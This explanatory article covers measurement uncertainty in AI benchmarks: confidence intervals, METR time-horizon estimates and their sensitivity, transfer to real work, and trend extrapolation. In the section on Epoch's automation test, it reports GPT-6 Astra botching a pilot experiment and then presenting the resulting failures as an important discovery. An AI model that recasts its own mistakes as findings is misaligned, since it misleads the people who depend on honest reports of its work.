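Claims that one AI model has overtaken another often rest on a gap too small for the test to measure reliably. If one model scores 82% on a 500-question benchmark and another scores 80%, the first got ten more questions right. With 500 different questions of the same kind, it might have come second. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to account for the luck of which questions are included, using statistics that other sciences have long applied to experiments.

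Miller, who works at Anthropic, wrote that AI developers usually put the highest score in bold without necessarily testing whether the lead could be due to chance. The Llama 3 report was an exception because it gave confidence intervals, though Miller thought some were too narrow and others too wide. It isn't clear how much reporting has improved since 2024.

### Percentage scores

Miller treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger set that its makers could have used. The model's score is then an estimate of how it would do on the whole set, and the standard error is the typical size of the mistake in that estimate. When every answer is simply right or wrong, the formula is

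standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 80% on 500 questions, this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so it runs from 76.5% to 83.5%. Because n is inside a square root, halving the error takes four times as many questions.

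The score of 82% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. To find the standard error of the gap between the two models, you square the two models' standard errors, add them and take the square root, which gives about 2.5 points. The interval for the two-point lead runs from −2.9 to 6.9 points, so the model with the lower score could easily be the better one.

That calculation does not account for the models answering the same questions and tending to get the same ones wrong. An unusually hard set of questions lowers both scores but has less effect on the gap between them. Miller therefore recommends comparing the models question by question. The difference is zero when both are right or both are wrong, so the error in the estimated gap depends mostly on how often only one is right.

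The table shows this for the same two scores. In every row, one model has 410 correct answers and the other has 400.

| Comparison | Standard error of the lead | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring that the questions are the same | 2.5 points | −2.9 to 6.9 |
| Models disagree on 50 questions, and the leader is right on 30 of them | 1.4 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |
| Models disagree on 20 questions, and the leader is right on 15 of them | 0.9 points | 0.3 to 3.7 |

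The last row is the only one where the lead is hard to attribute to chance. Readers can't tell from the two percentages alone which row applies, so Miller asks developers to publish the paired differences, their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

A score is less precise when the test's questions are related. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that the standard error on DROP was 0.44 points if the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 if they were grouped by passage. Ignoring the grouping therefore makes the score look about three times as precise as it is.

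Miller combines these points in an invented comparison of two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a math test, while Dreadnought leads by about 3 points on both a coding test and a multilingual math test. Although Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, only Galleon's lead is too large to dismiss as chance after a paired analysis that allows for the grouping of related questions. Dreadnought's leads are less certain because the coding test has only 164 questions, and the multilingual test's 2,500 questions are the same 250 questions in different languages.

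Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, a benchmark needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of three points. By the same formula, detecting a two-point gap takes about 2,200. Asking each question several times helps only to a limited extent, because it averages out chance variation in the model's answers but not in the choice of questions. In one of Miller's examples, collecting ten answers per question instead of one on a 198-question test reduces the smallest gap it can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

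### Why the newest time horizons are so uncertain

METR publishes intervals with its time horizons, and for recent models they are very wide. Kwa's METR note gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is about 12 hours, and Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. That interval lies entirely within the one for Opus 4.6.

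Kwa says the intervals used to extend by a factor of about two in each direction. They widened because the models were failing fewer and fewer of the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary benchmarks, where the best scores bunch together just below the maximum. METR's method needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it passes, because without enough failures the results can't set an upper limit on the horizon.

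Only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's January 2026 suite take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. The upper end of the Opus 4.6 interval is more than twice as long as the longest task, so it comes from extending the fitted curve to lengths at which METR had no tasks.

The many short tasks add little precision to the estimate of the horizon. In a logistic curve with a fixed slope, the information a task gives about the horizon is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of success. This is 0.25 for a task with even odds and about 0.02 for a task with a 98% chance of success, so about 13 of the easy tasks provide as much information as one task near the horizon.

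Extra runs don't add much precision either, because a model's repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way. Many of the tasks also resemble each other. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks and calculate their own intervals with the family as the unit, for much the same reason that Miller groups questions by passage.

Tasks near the horizon were already scarce when a complaint on LessWrong pointed out that METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. If a model passes half of 14 tasks, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 76%. METR's curve also uses tasks outside that range, so the horizon is less uncertain than it would be from those 14 tasks alone.

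A few tasks can greatly change a model's estimated time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, yet METR put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model had failed all of the roughly six tasks that take two to four hours. These were mostly hacking contests, so it may have failed them as much because of their subject as their length.

METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

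Longer tasks would help, and METR said in its February progress report that it must build them. But Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, because METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would take several weeks away from their jobs. In March, Cotra thought METR might struggle to create enough suitable tasks to measure models through the end of the year. METR's November update did add far longer tasks, Newsroom America reports.

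### How much the analysis matters

The published interval mainly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. The result also depends on which curve METR chooses, which tasks it counts and how long it decides each one takes a person. In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons to find out how much such choices matter, concentrating on Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

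| Calculation | 50% horizon, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Before METR corrected a mistake in the fitting | about 14.5 hours |
| After the correction | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| Counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Adjusting for errors in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Leaving out tasks with public solutions | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Leaving out those tasks and adjusting the human times | 5 hours 20 minutes |

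The mistake was in a technique called regularization, and it made METR's curves too shallow. Most of the suite's tasks are much shorter than a strong model's horizon, so the data constrain its curve mainly at the short end. A shallower curve then falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon too long. For weak models, the error made the horizon too short.

The shape of the curve can have a similar effect. A logistic curve makes success on very short tasks almost certain, but models occasionally fail them. METR's fitting procedure penalizes each failure by the logarithm of the probability that the curve gave it. A failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success carries ten times the penalty of one where it predicted 50%. The procedure avoids these large penalties by making the whole curve shallower.

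Barry tested this by counting every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success. This change can only improve Opus 4.6's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. So a few careless mistakes on easy tasks had raised the model's 50% horizon, which is the headline measure, and lowered its stricter 80% horizon.

Barry also tried other kinds of curve, including some that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and some that average the results on tasks of similar length. Across the reasonable options, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. To compare the curves, Barry hid one family of tasks at a time and used each curve to predict the hidden results. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted them best.

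The instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training. Leaving out those tasks had the most striking effect, cutting the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%. For most models, the horizon changed by no more than 5% to 10%.

Barry found that nearly all of the drop came from a few long machine-learning tasks that involve optimizing something, such as making a program run faster. On one of these, Opus 4.5 always failed and Opus 4.6 always succeeded. Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect a result, rather than cheating. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere.

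Barry was least sure about errors in the human times. Barry estimated that 80% of individual people's times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Even if these errors are as likely to be too high as too low, they don't cancel out among the longest tasks. If METR records an 8-hour task as taking 16 hours, it joins the longest tasks in the suite, but at 4 hours it would sit among many others. The longest recorded times are therefore more likely to be overestimates, which makes the strongest models' horizons too long.

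Nobody can remove these errors without knowing the true times, so Barry estimated their effect with a method called SIMEX. It adds more random error to the human times, measures how much the horizon grows, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizon with no error. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 7 hours 38 minutes. Barry warns against relying on that figure, because adding error sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. The true reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task lowers recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

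Most of Barry's changes shorten the newest models' horizons, but this doesn't prove that METR's figures are too high overall. Barry didn't account for people's failed attempts. ErnestScribbler found that doing so lengthens horizons, which could cancel much of the reduction. ErnestScribbler also found that including the uncertainty in the human times widens METR's intervals by 14%, a modest change given how wide they already are.

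Every figure in the table is inside METR's interval for Opus 4.6, though the last is only just above the lower end. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. Anyone who repeats "12 hours" without the interval leaves out a large uncertainty.

### Overlapping intervals and the trend

People who know about intervals sometimes make the opposite mistake and assume that two models are equal because their intervals overlap. Suppose one model scores 80% on 500 questions and another scores 85%. Their intervals overlap, running from 76.5% to 83.5% and from 81.9% to 88.1%. But the interval for the five-point gap runs from 0.3 to 9.7 points, which excludes zero. Comparing the two models question by question would usually narrow that interval.

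METR's published intervals for time horizons don't show how uncertain the difference between two models is, because its bootstrap redraws the task suite separately for each model. A redrawn suite with fewer hard tasks would tend to lengthen both models' horizons. A proper comparison would give both models the same redrawn suite each time and record the ratio of their horizons. Kwa says that errors in relative comparisons are somewhat smaller than the separate intervals suggest, because the models' results are correlated.

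The intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap heavily, for example, but their results on individual tasks are easier to tell apart. Barry lists six public tasks that Opus 4.5 did not always complete. Opus 4.6 did better on five of them, and both models failed the sixth every time. The comparison is useful alongside the two horizons, but it favors Opus 4.6 because it leaves out the public tasks that Opus 4.5 always completed, on which Opus 4.6 could only have tied or done worse. Lee concludes that Opus 4.6 is clearly better than earlier models, but that it is hard to know by how much.

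A wide interval for one model also has little effect on a trend that covers a huge range. Going from GPT-2's 2 seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours takes about 14.4 doublings. The two models came out roughly seven years apart, so the horizon doubled every 5.8 months on average. The top of Opus 4.6's interval is twelve times the bottom, but the doubling time would be 6.4 months if the true horizon were at the bottom and 5.0 months if it were at the top, a difference of about six weeks.

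This rough check uses only two models, but fuller analyses, such as ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, also find the long-run trend much steadier than the individual horizons. Even if every horizon were off by the reanalysis's factor of 2.3, the date when models reached any given length would shift by only about eight months, assuming a doubling time of seven months. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's data and found that they matched it equally well and agreed about the past.

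The trend is much less certain over short periods. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5 hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had a horizon of 12 hours. That is a doubling every two months, far faster than the long-run rate. Without the public tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon is about 7 hours and Opus 4.5's probably changes little, so the doubling time is closer to five months.

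## Whether results carry over to other work

Even if METR could measure a time horizon with no uncertainty, it could still be wrong for other work. Applying it there means assuming that the suite resembles the task distribution, the wider population of tasks it is meant to represent, and that assumption may be false.

A model's average success rate on a mixture of tasks is

average = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

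where each p is the model's success rate on one kind of task and each w is that kind's share of the mixture. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of tidy tasks and 30% of messy ones. On a suite where four fifths of the tasks are tidy, it scores 78%. In a job where 70% of the tasks are messy, the same model succeeds only 48% of the time.

If you know what your own work consists of, and the suite has tasks of each kind, you can reweight the score to match. You need evidence from elsewhere for any kind of work the suite leaves out.

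### What test suites leave out

Benchmark makers favor self-contained tasks that a program can grade, because these are easy to run many times and test every model in the same way. Kwa and colleagues noted differences from real work beyond those Witkin emphasizes. Few of METR's tasks require careful use of a limited resource, and little in the environment changes unless the AI changes it. At a company, a colleague may be rewriting the same code a programmer is working on.

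In 2025, when the best models had time horizons of about an hour, people were still writing their own emails, even though most emails take much less time than that. An Epoch AI essay from that year examined what had stopped an AI from answering some emails its author had received. To reply to a message about a job, the AI would need to know whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free to talk. To follow up on a project, it would need to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation.

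The models of the time could already write a plausible email, so a test of writing would not have revealed the problem. Some of the missing information, such as a calendar, is easy to supply. Recording everybody's conversations is much harder and raises privacy problems. AI could therefore also take over more work without better models, if companies reorganized the work around the existing ones.

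A time horizon also depends on the subject being tested. The essay cites the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who pointed out that a time horizon based on chess would have been hours or days for the computers of the early 1990s. The calculation relies on a speculative conversion from chess ratings to human time, but few people would have taken the result as a forecast for office work.

*GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a more recent benchmark built for the research firm SemiAnalysis, covers 11 fields that its creators consider the most valuable for advanced AI, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. It deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Neither number is the share of human work that AI can do. Kan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to base a benchmark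 on the whole economy, because the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few sectors. That is a reasonable way to choose tasks for tracking the best models, but an insurance company can't learn much from the 12% score.

### Messier tasks and stricter grading

The closest evidence to METR's headline result comes from the same suite of tasks. METR's researchers listed 16 factors that make real work messy, such as an environment that changes by itself or grading that isn't purely automatic. They counted how many applied to each task that takes people at least a minute, then compared the messier half with the tidier half. The success rate on the messier half was no more than 30%, which is the result Witkin wanted METR to put first.

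The low scores are good evidence that the headline horizon overstates how well the models do on messy work. But Kwa and colleagues also found no sign that models were improving more slowly on the messier half of the tasks, which supports the trend. The results are from models released by early 2025, and the messier half wasn't very messy, since none of the tasks had more than 8 of the 16 messiness factors.

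The grading method can affect results as much as the task itself. In August 2025, METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from open-source software projects, comparing automatic grading with a fuller review by people. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks. When METR staff read the code that had passed, they found none of it ready to use as it was. The code typically did what the task required but lacked proper tests or documentation, or was poorly written.

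METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to a later note on the same problem, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. SWE-bench is a benchmark of real programming problems, and a PR (pull request) is a proposed change to a project's code, which is merged if the project accepts it. A test-based score overstates how much of the code people can use straight away. But some faults in rejected changes take only a few minutes to fix, so the share of changes people would accept as they stand understates how much work the AI has saved them.

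A job's size may also be a weaker guide to its difficulty for AI outside METR's suite. On SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark made from real freelance programming jobs, the price of a job did not predict whether a model would succeed. Price is a poor measure of how long a job takes a person, since a client might pay more for an urgent job than a long one. Still, you can't assume that models will do better on smaller jobs under every measure of size.

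In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied the method to existing benchmarks in several fields. Time horizons for visual computer use, where a model looks at a screen and operates the computer as a person would, were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The ratio is approximate because METR mostly had to estimate how long the tasks take people, but modest errors in those estimates could not explain so large a gap.

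The rates of growth were much closer together. A commenter on Witkin's article cited this study as evidence against the prediction that exponential growth wouldn't extend beyond software. It is decent evidence on that point, but it doesn't mean that the software horizon applies elsewhere, and the gap itself is now out of date. When Epoch AI published its essay, the best systems succeeded on a little over 40% of the computer-use tasks in the original OSWorld, on which people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% was on the newer OSWorld 2.0.

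Even the more open-ended tasks in METR's November 2026 update cover a limited range of work, because Kinniment and colleagues chose evaluations relevant to how much AI could speed up AI research. Success on them would be better evidence about work at an AI company than at a hospital or law firm.

### What OpenAI's staff hand over

AI companies have begun to publish data on how well models do the work that the companies' own researchers give them. These tasks weren't designed as tests, so they are much less artificial than benchmark tasks, but nobody controls which tasks the data includes.

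OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, is the most detailed example. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarizes the main results. Of tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, AI agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For four- to eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

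OpenAI had explained its general approach in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at the task in each session, and OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. If vague or complicated tasks are more likely to have uncertain outcomes, the remaining tasks are clearer or simpler than the work as a whole. OpenAI also counts people who build infrastructure or manage projects as researchers. It changed its method for the November comparison, so the two reports' success rates aren't directly comparable.

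The 35% includes only tasks that agents completed without human intervention. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. A researcher who spends two minutes correcting an agent and gets back a day's work would probably still call the task a success.

OpenAI estimated that from August to mid-October agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. The summary of Udinmwen's article for the technology site TechRadar, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), turned the second figure into a claim that agents "fail 75%" of such coding tasks. Agents may have finished some of that 75% with a little help.

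The same distinction applies to OpenAI's claim in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with agents finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. A reader who skipped the words "under human direction" could think the agents were able to do such research on their own.

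The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that results may have improved since March because the models got better or because the researchers got better at choosing what to give them. The choice of tasks could matter because agents complete 79% of monitoring tasks but only 25% of those involving serving code. If a group of tasks were split evenly between the two, agents would complete 52% of them at those rates. If researchers raised the share of monitoring to two thirds, the figure would be 61%, with no change in the model.

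The choice of tasks can also hide improvement. In September, OpenAI said its researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If they were also choosing harder tasks within each band of human time, the success rates would understate how much the models had improved. OpenAI cautioned that its figures do not isolate changes in capability, and they do not show whether the choice of tasks overstated or understated improvement overall.

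### Testing AI on an employer's own terms

Epoch AI avoided the problem of delegation by choosing the tasks first. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested six models on work that the group's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models' work was graded against the standards staff would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task. In October, the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

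The score of about two thirds is the share of requirements that the work met, so it doesn't mean that AI did two thirds of the job. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it, because of the requirements it missed. The requirements that the models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

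A simple pass mark can miss mistakes like one GPT-6 Astra made while running a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models' abilities. When Epoch asked Fable 5.1 for a graphic and gave it plenty of examples of the group's style, it produced a chart cluttered with far too much information.

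The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on work that depends on judgment. This fits the pattern in METR's messier tasks, but Epoch is one small research group, and its own staff wrote the standards. Hong and colleagues also dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. This biases the results, because removing tasks as soon as AI can do them keeps the average low even while AI takes over more of the work.

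Hong's November test, with newer models, had the same result. Neither test shows how much AI can help staff, because a flawed first draft may still save time.

METR ran a randomized trial in 2025 to measure how much AI helps programmers. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed it had made them faster. The trial showed that the tools of early 2025 slowed these developers on code they already knew, but people have since cited it as proof that AI slows programmers in general.

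In its follow-up progress report, METR said that newer models, by contrast, seemed to speed developers up considerably, but that it could no longer trust the design of the trial. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to help a lot and didn't want to risk working without it. The true speedup was therefore probably larger than the measured one. Many developers were also running agents on several tasks at once, so the time they spent on any single task was hard to interpret.

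OpenAI's data has nearly the opposite problem. OpenAI's researchers can give agents the tasks that suit agents, while METR's developers held those tasks back. In both cases, people's growing sense of what AI is good at affected which tasks could be measured.

### A gap of 33 times

Naam's ratios, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google, depend on converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR-style time horizons. He compared these, at 80% success, with horizons based on the work that people at the two companies gave their own models. The forecasts in AI 2027, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, were more than 110 times as long as either company's horizon.

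A second comparison gives even larger ratios. Naam puts the converted 80% horizon of the best model on September 1 at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times his estimate for Google, implying internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The earlier ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because Naam matched the models on the two sides, while the larger ratios also include the difference between the best model available and the models the companies' staff were using.

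METR's formula can give a horizon of only 12 minutes to agents that finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour tasks. Suppose every task in a band has the length at the band's midpoint on a log scale, which is 2 hours 50 minutes for the shorter band and 5 hours 40 minutes for the longer one. The success rates for the two bands then determine the whole curve.

| OpenAI's delegated tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
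|---|---|---|
| Unaided success, 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Unaided success, 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Slope of the fitted curve, β | 1.0 | 0.66 |
| 50% horizon from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 16 minutes in the last row is close to Naam's figure, so his estimate of OpenAI's horizon is at least plausible. But the calculation uses no tasks shorter than two hours, so the 80% horizon comes from extending the curve far below that length, where a small change in slope greatly changes the estimate.

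The other side of the comparison also has a weakness, because the 33 and 41 come from converted index scores rather than horizons that METR measured. ECI combines many kinds of benchmark, while METR's tasks are mostly about software. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, and gives Fable 5.1 167 for software engineering. Astra has the higher overall index, so the conversion would give it the longer horizon even though Fable scores higher in software. The conversion also extends to task lengths that METR could hardly test.

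A rough comparison is possible without the index. METR measured horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, of about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over an hour at 80%. These are about 14 times and 5 times the March horizons in the table. The comparison is between one company's model and another company's staff, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide that the first ratio could be anywhere from 6 to 78. The gap is still clear, but a good part of Naam's 33 may come from the conversion or from the months since March.

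Some of the gap may arise because the two horizons are based on different people's hours. METR times newcomers to a project, while OpenAI describes its bands as the estimated time a human would take, which could mean a researcher who already knows the code. If the 5-to-18-fold difference between METR's contractors and maintainers applied here, a 33-fold gap would shrink to between about 2-fold and 7-fold, though this is only a rough guide.

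An addendum to Naam's article discusses three objections: that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies, and that some of the tasks may be impossible. The third is easy to underestimate. Benchmark makers try to remove broken tasks, but a researcher may ask an agent for something it can't do, because it lacks access to a system or because the idea was never going to work. If a fifth of the tasks were like this, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

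If 20% of the tasks in both bands were impossible, the October success rates in the table would rise to 57.5% and 43.75% on the remaining tasks, and the 80% horizon would be 44 minutes instead of 16. If half of the tasks were impossible, which seems very unlikely, the horizon would be about four and a half hours, or 16 times the original figure. So impossible tasks could account for some of a 33-fold gap but probably not most of it. For a manager deciding how much to rely on an agent, an impossible request that the agent fails to flag is still a problem.

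Researchers' choices about what to delegate affect the gap less predictably. If they mostly hand over work that suits an agent, its success rate across all their work would be lower than the measured rate, and Naam's gap would be too small. If they do the easy parts themselves and hand over the tedious or stubborn ones, the gap would be too large. Data from a company where people trusted agents less would look different.

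It is harder to judge whether Anthropic is far ahead. Its main measure is the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a broad prompt, with a person supervising. The measure weights tasks by human time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. You can't compare the 26% with the 46% on OpenAI's measure, because they count different things.

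Naam says he uses little if any Anthropic data because the company hasn't published anything as detailed as OpenAI's, and he criticizes it for redacting the most compelling evidence from an outside assessment by METR. His complaint about openness is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection. The best Anthropic and OpenAI models tied at 65% on Epoch's test, which is some evidence against a very large lead, at least on that kind of work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some components of it.

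### A lower level or slower growth

Naam makes a second claim, that the gap is getting wider. He says that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's chart or AI 2027 would predict. This matters more than the size of the gap at any one time. If horizons for real work are 33 times shorter than benchmark horizons but grow just as fast, real work is simply behind by a fixed delay:

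delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

With a doubling time of seven months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about three years, and the 40-to-100-fold gap that METR found for visual computer use is a delay of three to four years. With a doubling time of four months, the 33-fold gap is a delay of less than two years. Predictions of the rate of improvement based on the benchmark would therefore be right, even though predictions of what AI could do at work today would be badly wrong.

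If horizons for real work grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay between them lengthens. Suppose benchmark horizons double every 7 months and real-work horizons every 14. A 33-fold gap becomes 66-fold after 14 months and keeps growing, so any forecast of real work based on the benchmark gets steadily worse.

OpenAI's figures can suggest fast or slow growth, depending on which success rate you choose. In the table, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 between March and October, doubling every five months, which is slightly faster than METR's long-run trend. The 80% horizon grew by a factor of only 1.3, a rate that doubles it every 19 months, which fits Naam's claim of slow growth.

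The results differ because the fitted curve got flatter. Agents improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, and the curve shows hardly any improvement when extended down to 15-minute tasks. Agents may really have become able to do longer tasks without becoming more reliable on short ones. But if a fixed share of tasks were impossible, the curve would flatten in the same way, because success rates on shorter tasks would reach their maximum first.

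If the calculation assumes that 20% of the tasks are impossible in both months, the 80% horizon grows from 19 minutes to 44, doubling every six months instead of every 19 months. The same assumption removed less than two thirds of the gap in level, but it removes nearly all of the evidence for slow growth. Naam's first claim is therefore much better supported than his second, unless OpenAI can show that very few of the tasks its researchers delegate are impossible.

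According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. That speedup may not extend to research with vaguer goals. If it doesn't, the gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and on open-ended work will widen, even though AI is getting better at both.

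## Whether a trend can be extended into the future

METR estimates a time horizon for each model, plots the logarithm of the horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the points. Most forecasts based on this chart start by extending the line to future models.

### What a straight line asserts

A straight line on a log scale means that the horizon grows by the same multiple in every equal period:

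horizon after m months = current horizon × 2^(m/D)

The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every 7 months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

The trend line describes a pattern without explaining it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method doesn't force the points into a line. The steady growth is therefore a real finding, but the next model may still miss the line because the method doesn't force that point onto it either.

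METR's trend line shows the time horizon doubling. That doesn't mean AI itself becomes twice as good each time, although Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the trend that way. Without the kind of even scale that Lewis describes, nobody can say whether capability is growing exponentially.

METR warns against treating the results on its chart as a full record of the most capable models, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a time horizon.

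### How the doubling time changed

METR's estimates of the doubling time have ranged from seven months to less than three. The table also shows what each estimate would mean over a year.

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | about 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2024 | Original | 109 days (3.6 months) | 10-fold |
| Since 2024 | January 2026 version | 89 days (2.9 months) | 17-fold |
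| November 2026 update | Much longer tasks added | about 3.6 months | 10-fold |

The tasks were the same, so the drop in doubling time from seven months to 109 days came from newer models and from starting the trend line in 2024. The change was already visible in August 2025, when *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

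The drop from 109 days to 89 came from METR changing its suite of tasks in late January 2026. Its list of updates shows no new models between December 19 and February 3. METR explained that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, which left little room to measure stronger models. The 89-day figure may well have been the better estimate, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the drop that AI progress had just sped up.

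METR's March correction to its curve fitting had a much smaller effect, although it lowered recent horizons more than earlier ones (METR, 2026). With a doubling time of 89 days, the horizon doubles about eight times in two years. Cutting the final horizon by 20%, the largest reduction METR reported, removes about a third of a doubling, which would raise the doubling time only to about 93 days.

The November figure from Kinniment and colleagues reflects both new models and new tasks, so comparing it with the 89-day estimate can't show how much of the difference comes from each. That would take a third estimate, with the older models run on the new tasks. Growth could have been steady since 2024, with the January suite making it look a little too fast, or it could have slowed slightly during 2026.

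Tom Cunningham's worry about estimated human times also applies to the new tasks. Suppose the estimates for the longest tasks are double what they should be, and that this doubles the newest models' horizons but doesn't affect those of models a year older. The true growth over that year would then be fivefold rather than the measured tenfold, and the doubling time would be 5.1 months rather than 3.6. The same error would hardly affect a trend measured over seven years.

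Retellings can mix up the different estimates of the doubling time. Newsroom America writes that METR's original plot showed a doubling every four months. The original paper's main estimate was about seven months, and a reader who doesn't know this would miss that the trend got faster.

### From 16 hours to a month of work

To find out when a steady trend would reach a given horizon, you count the doublings needed and multiply by the doubling time:

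months needed = D × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

A convenient starting point is 16 hours, METR's minimum estimate for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview it tested in March 2026. METR marked estimates above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it was then using. The target is a working month, which Kwa counts as 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long, or 3.4 doublings.

At a doubling time of 7 months, 3.4 doublings take about 24 months, so the trend reaches a working month around March 2028. At 3.6 months, they take about 12 months, which moves the date to March 2027. Kwa's date of 2030 came from extending the long-run line. The 2028 date uses a similar doubling time but is earlier because it starts from a recent model that was already well above that line.

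| Target horizon | Doublings from 16 hours | Months at D = 7 | Months at D = 3.6 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 1.3 | 9 | 5 | 4 months |
| Working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 24 | 12 | 12 months |
| Working year (about 2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 49 | 25 | 24 months |

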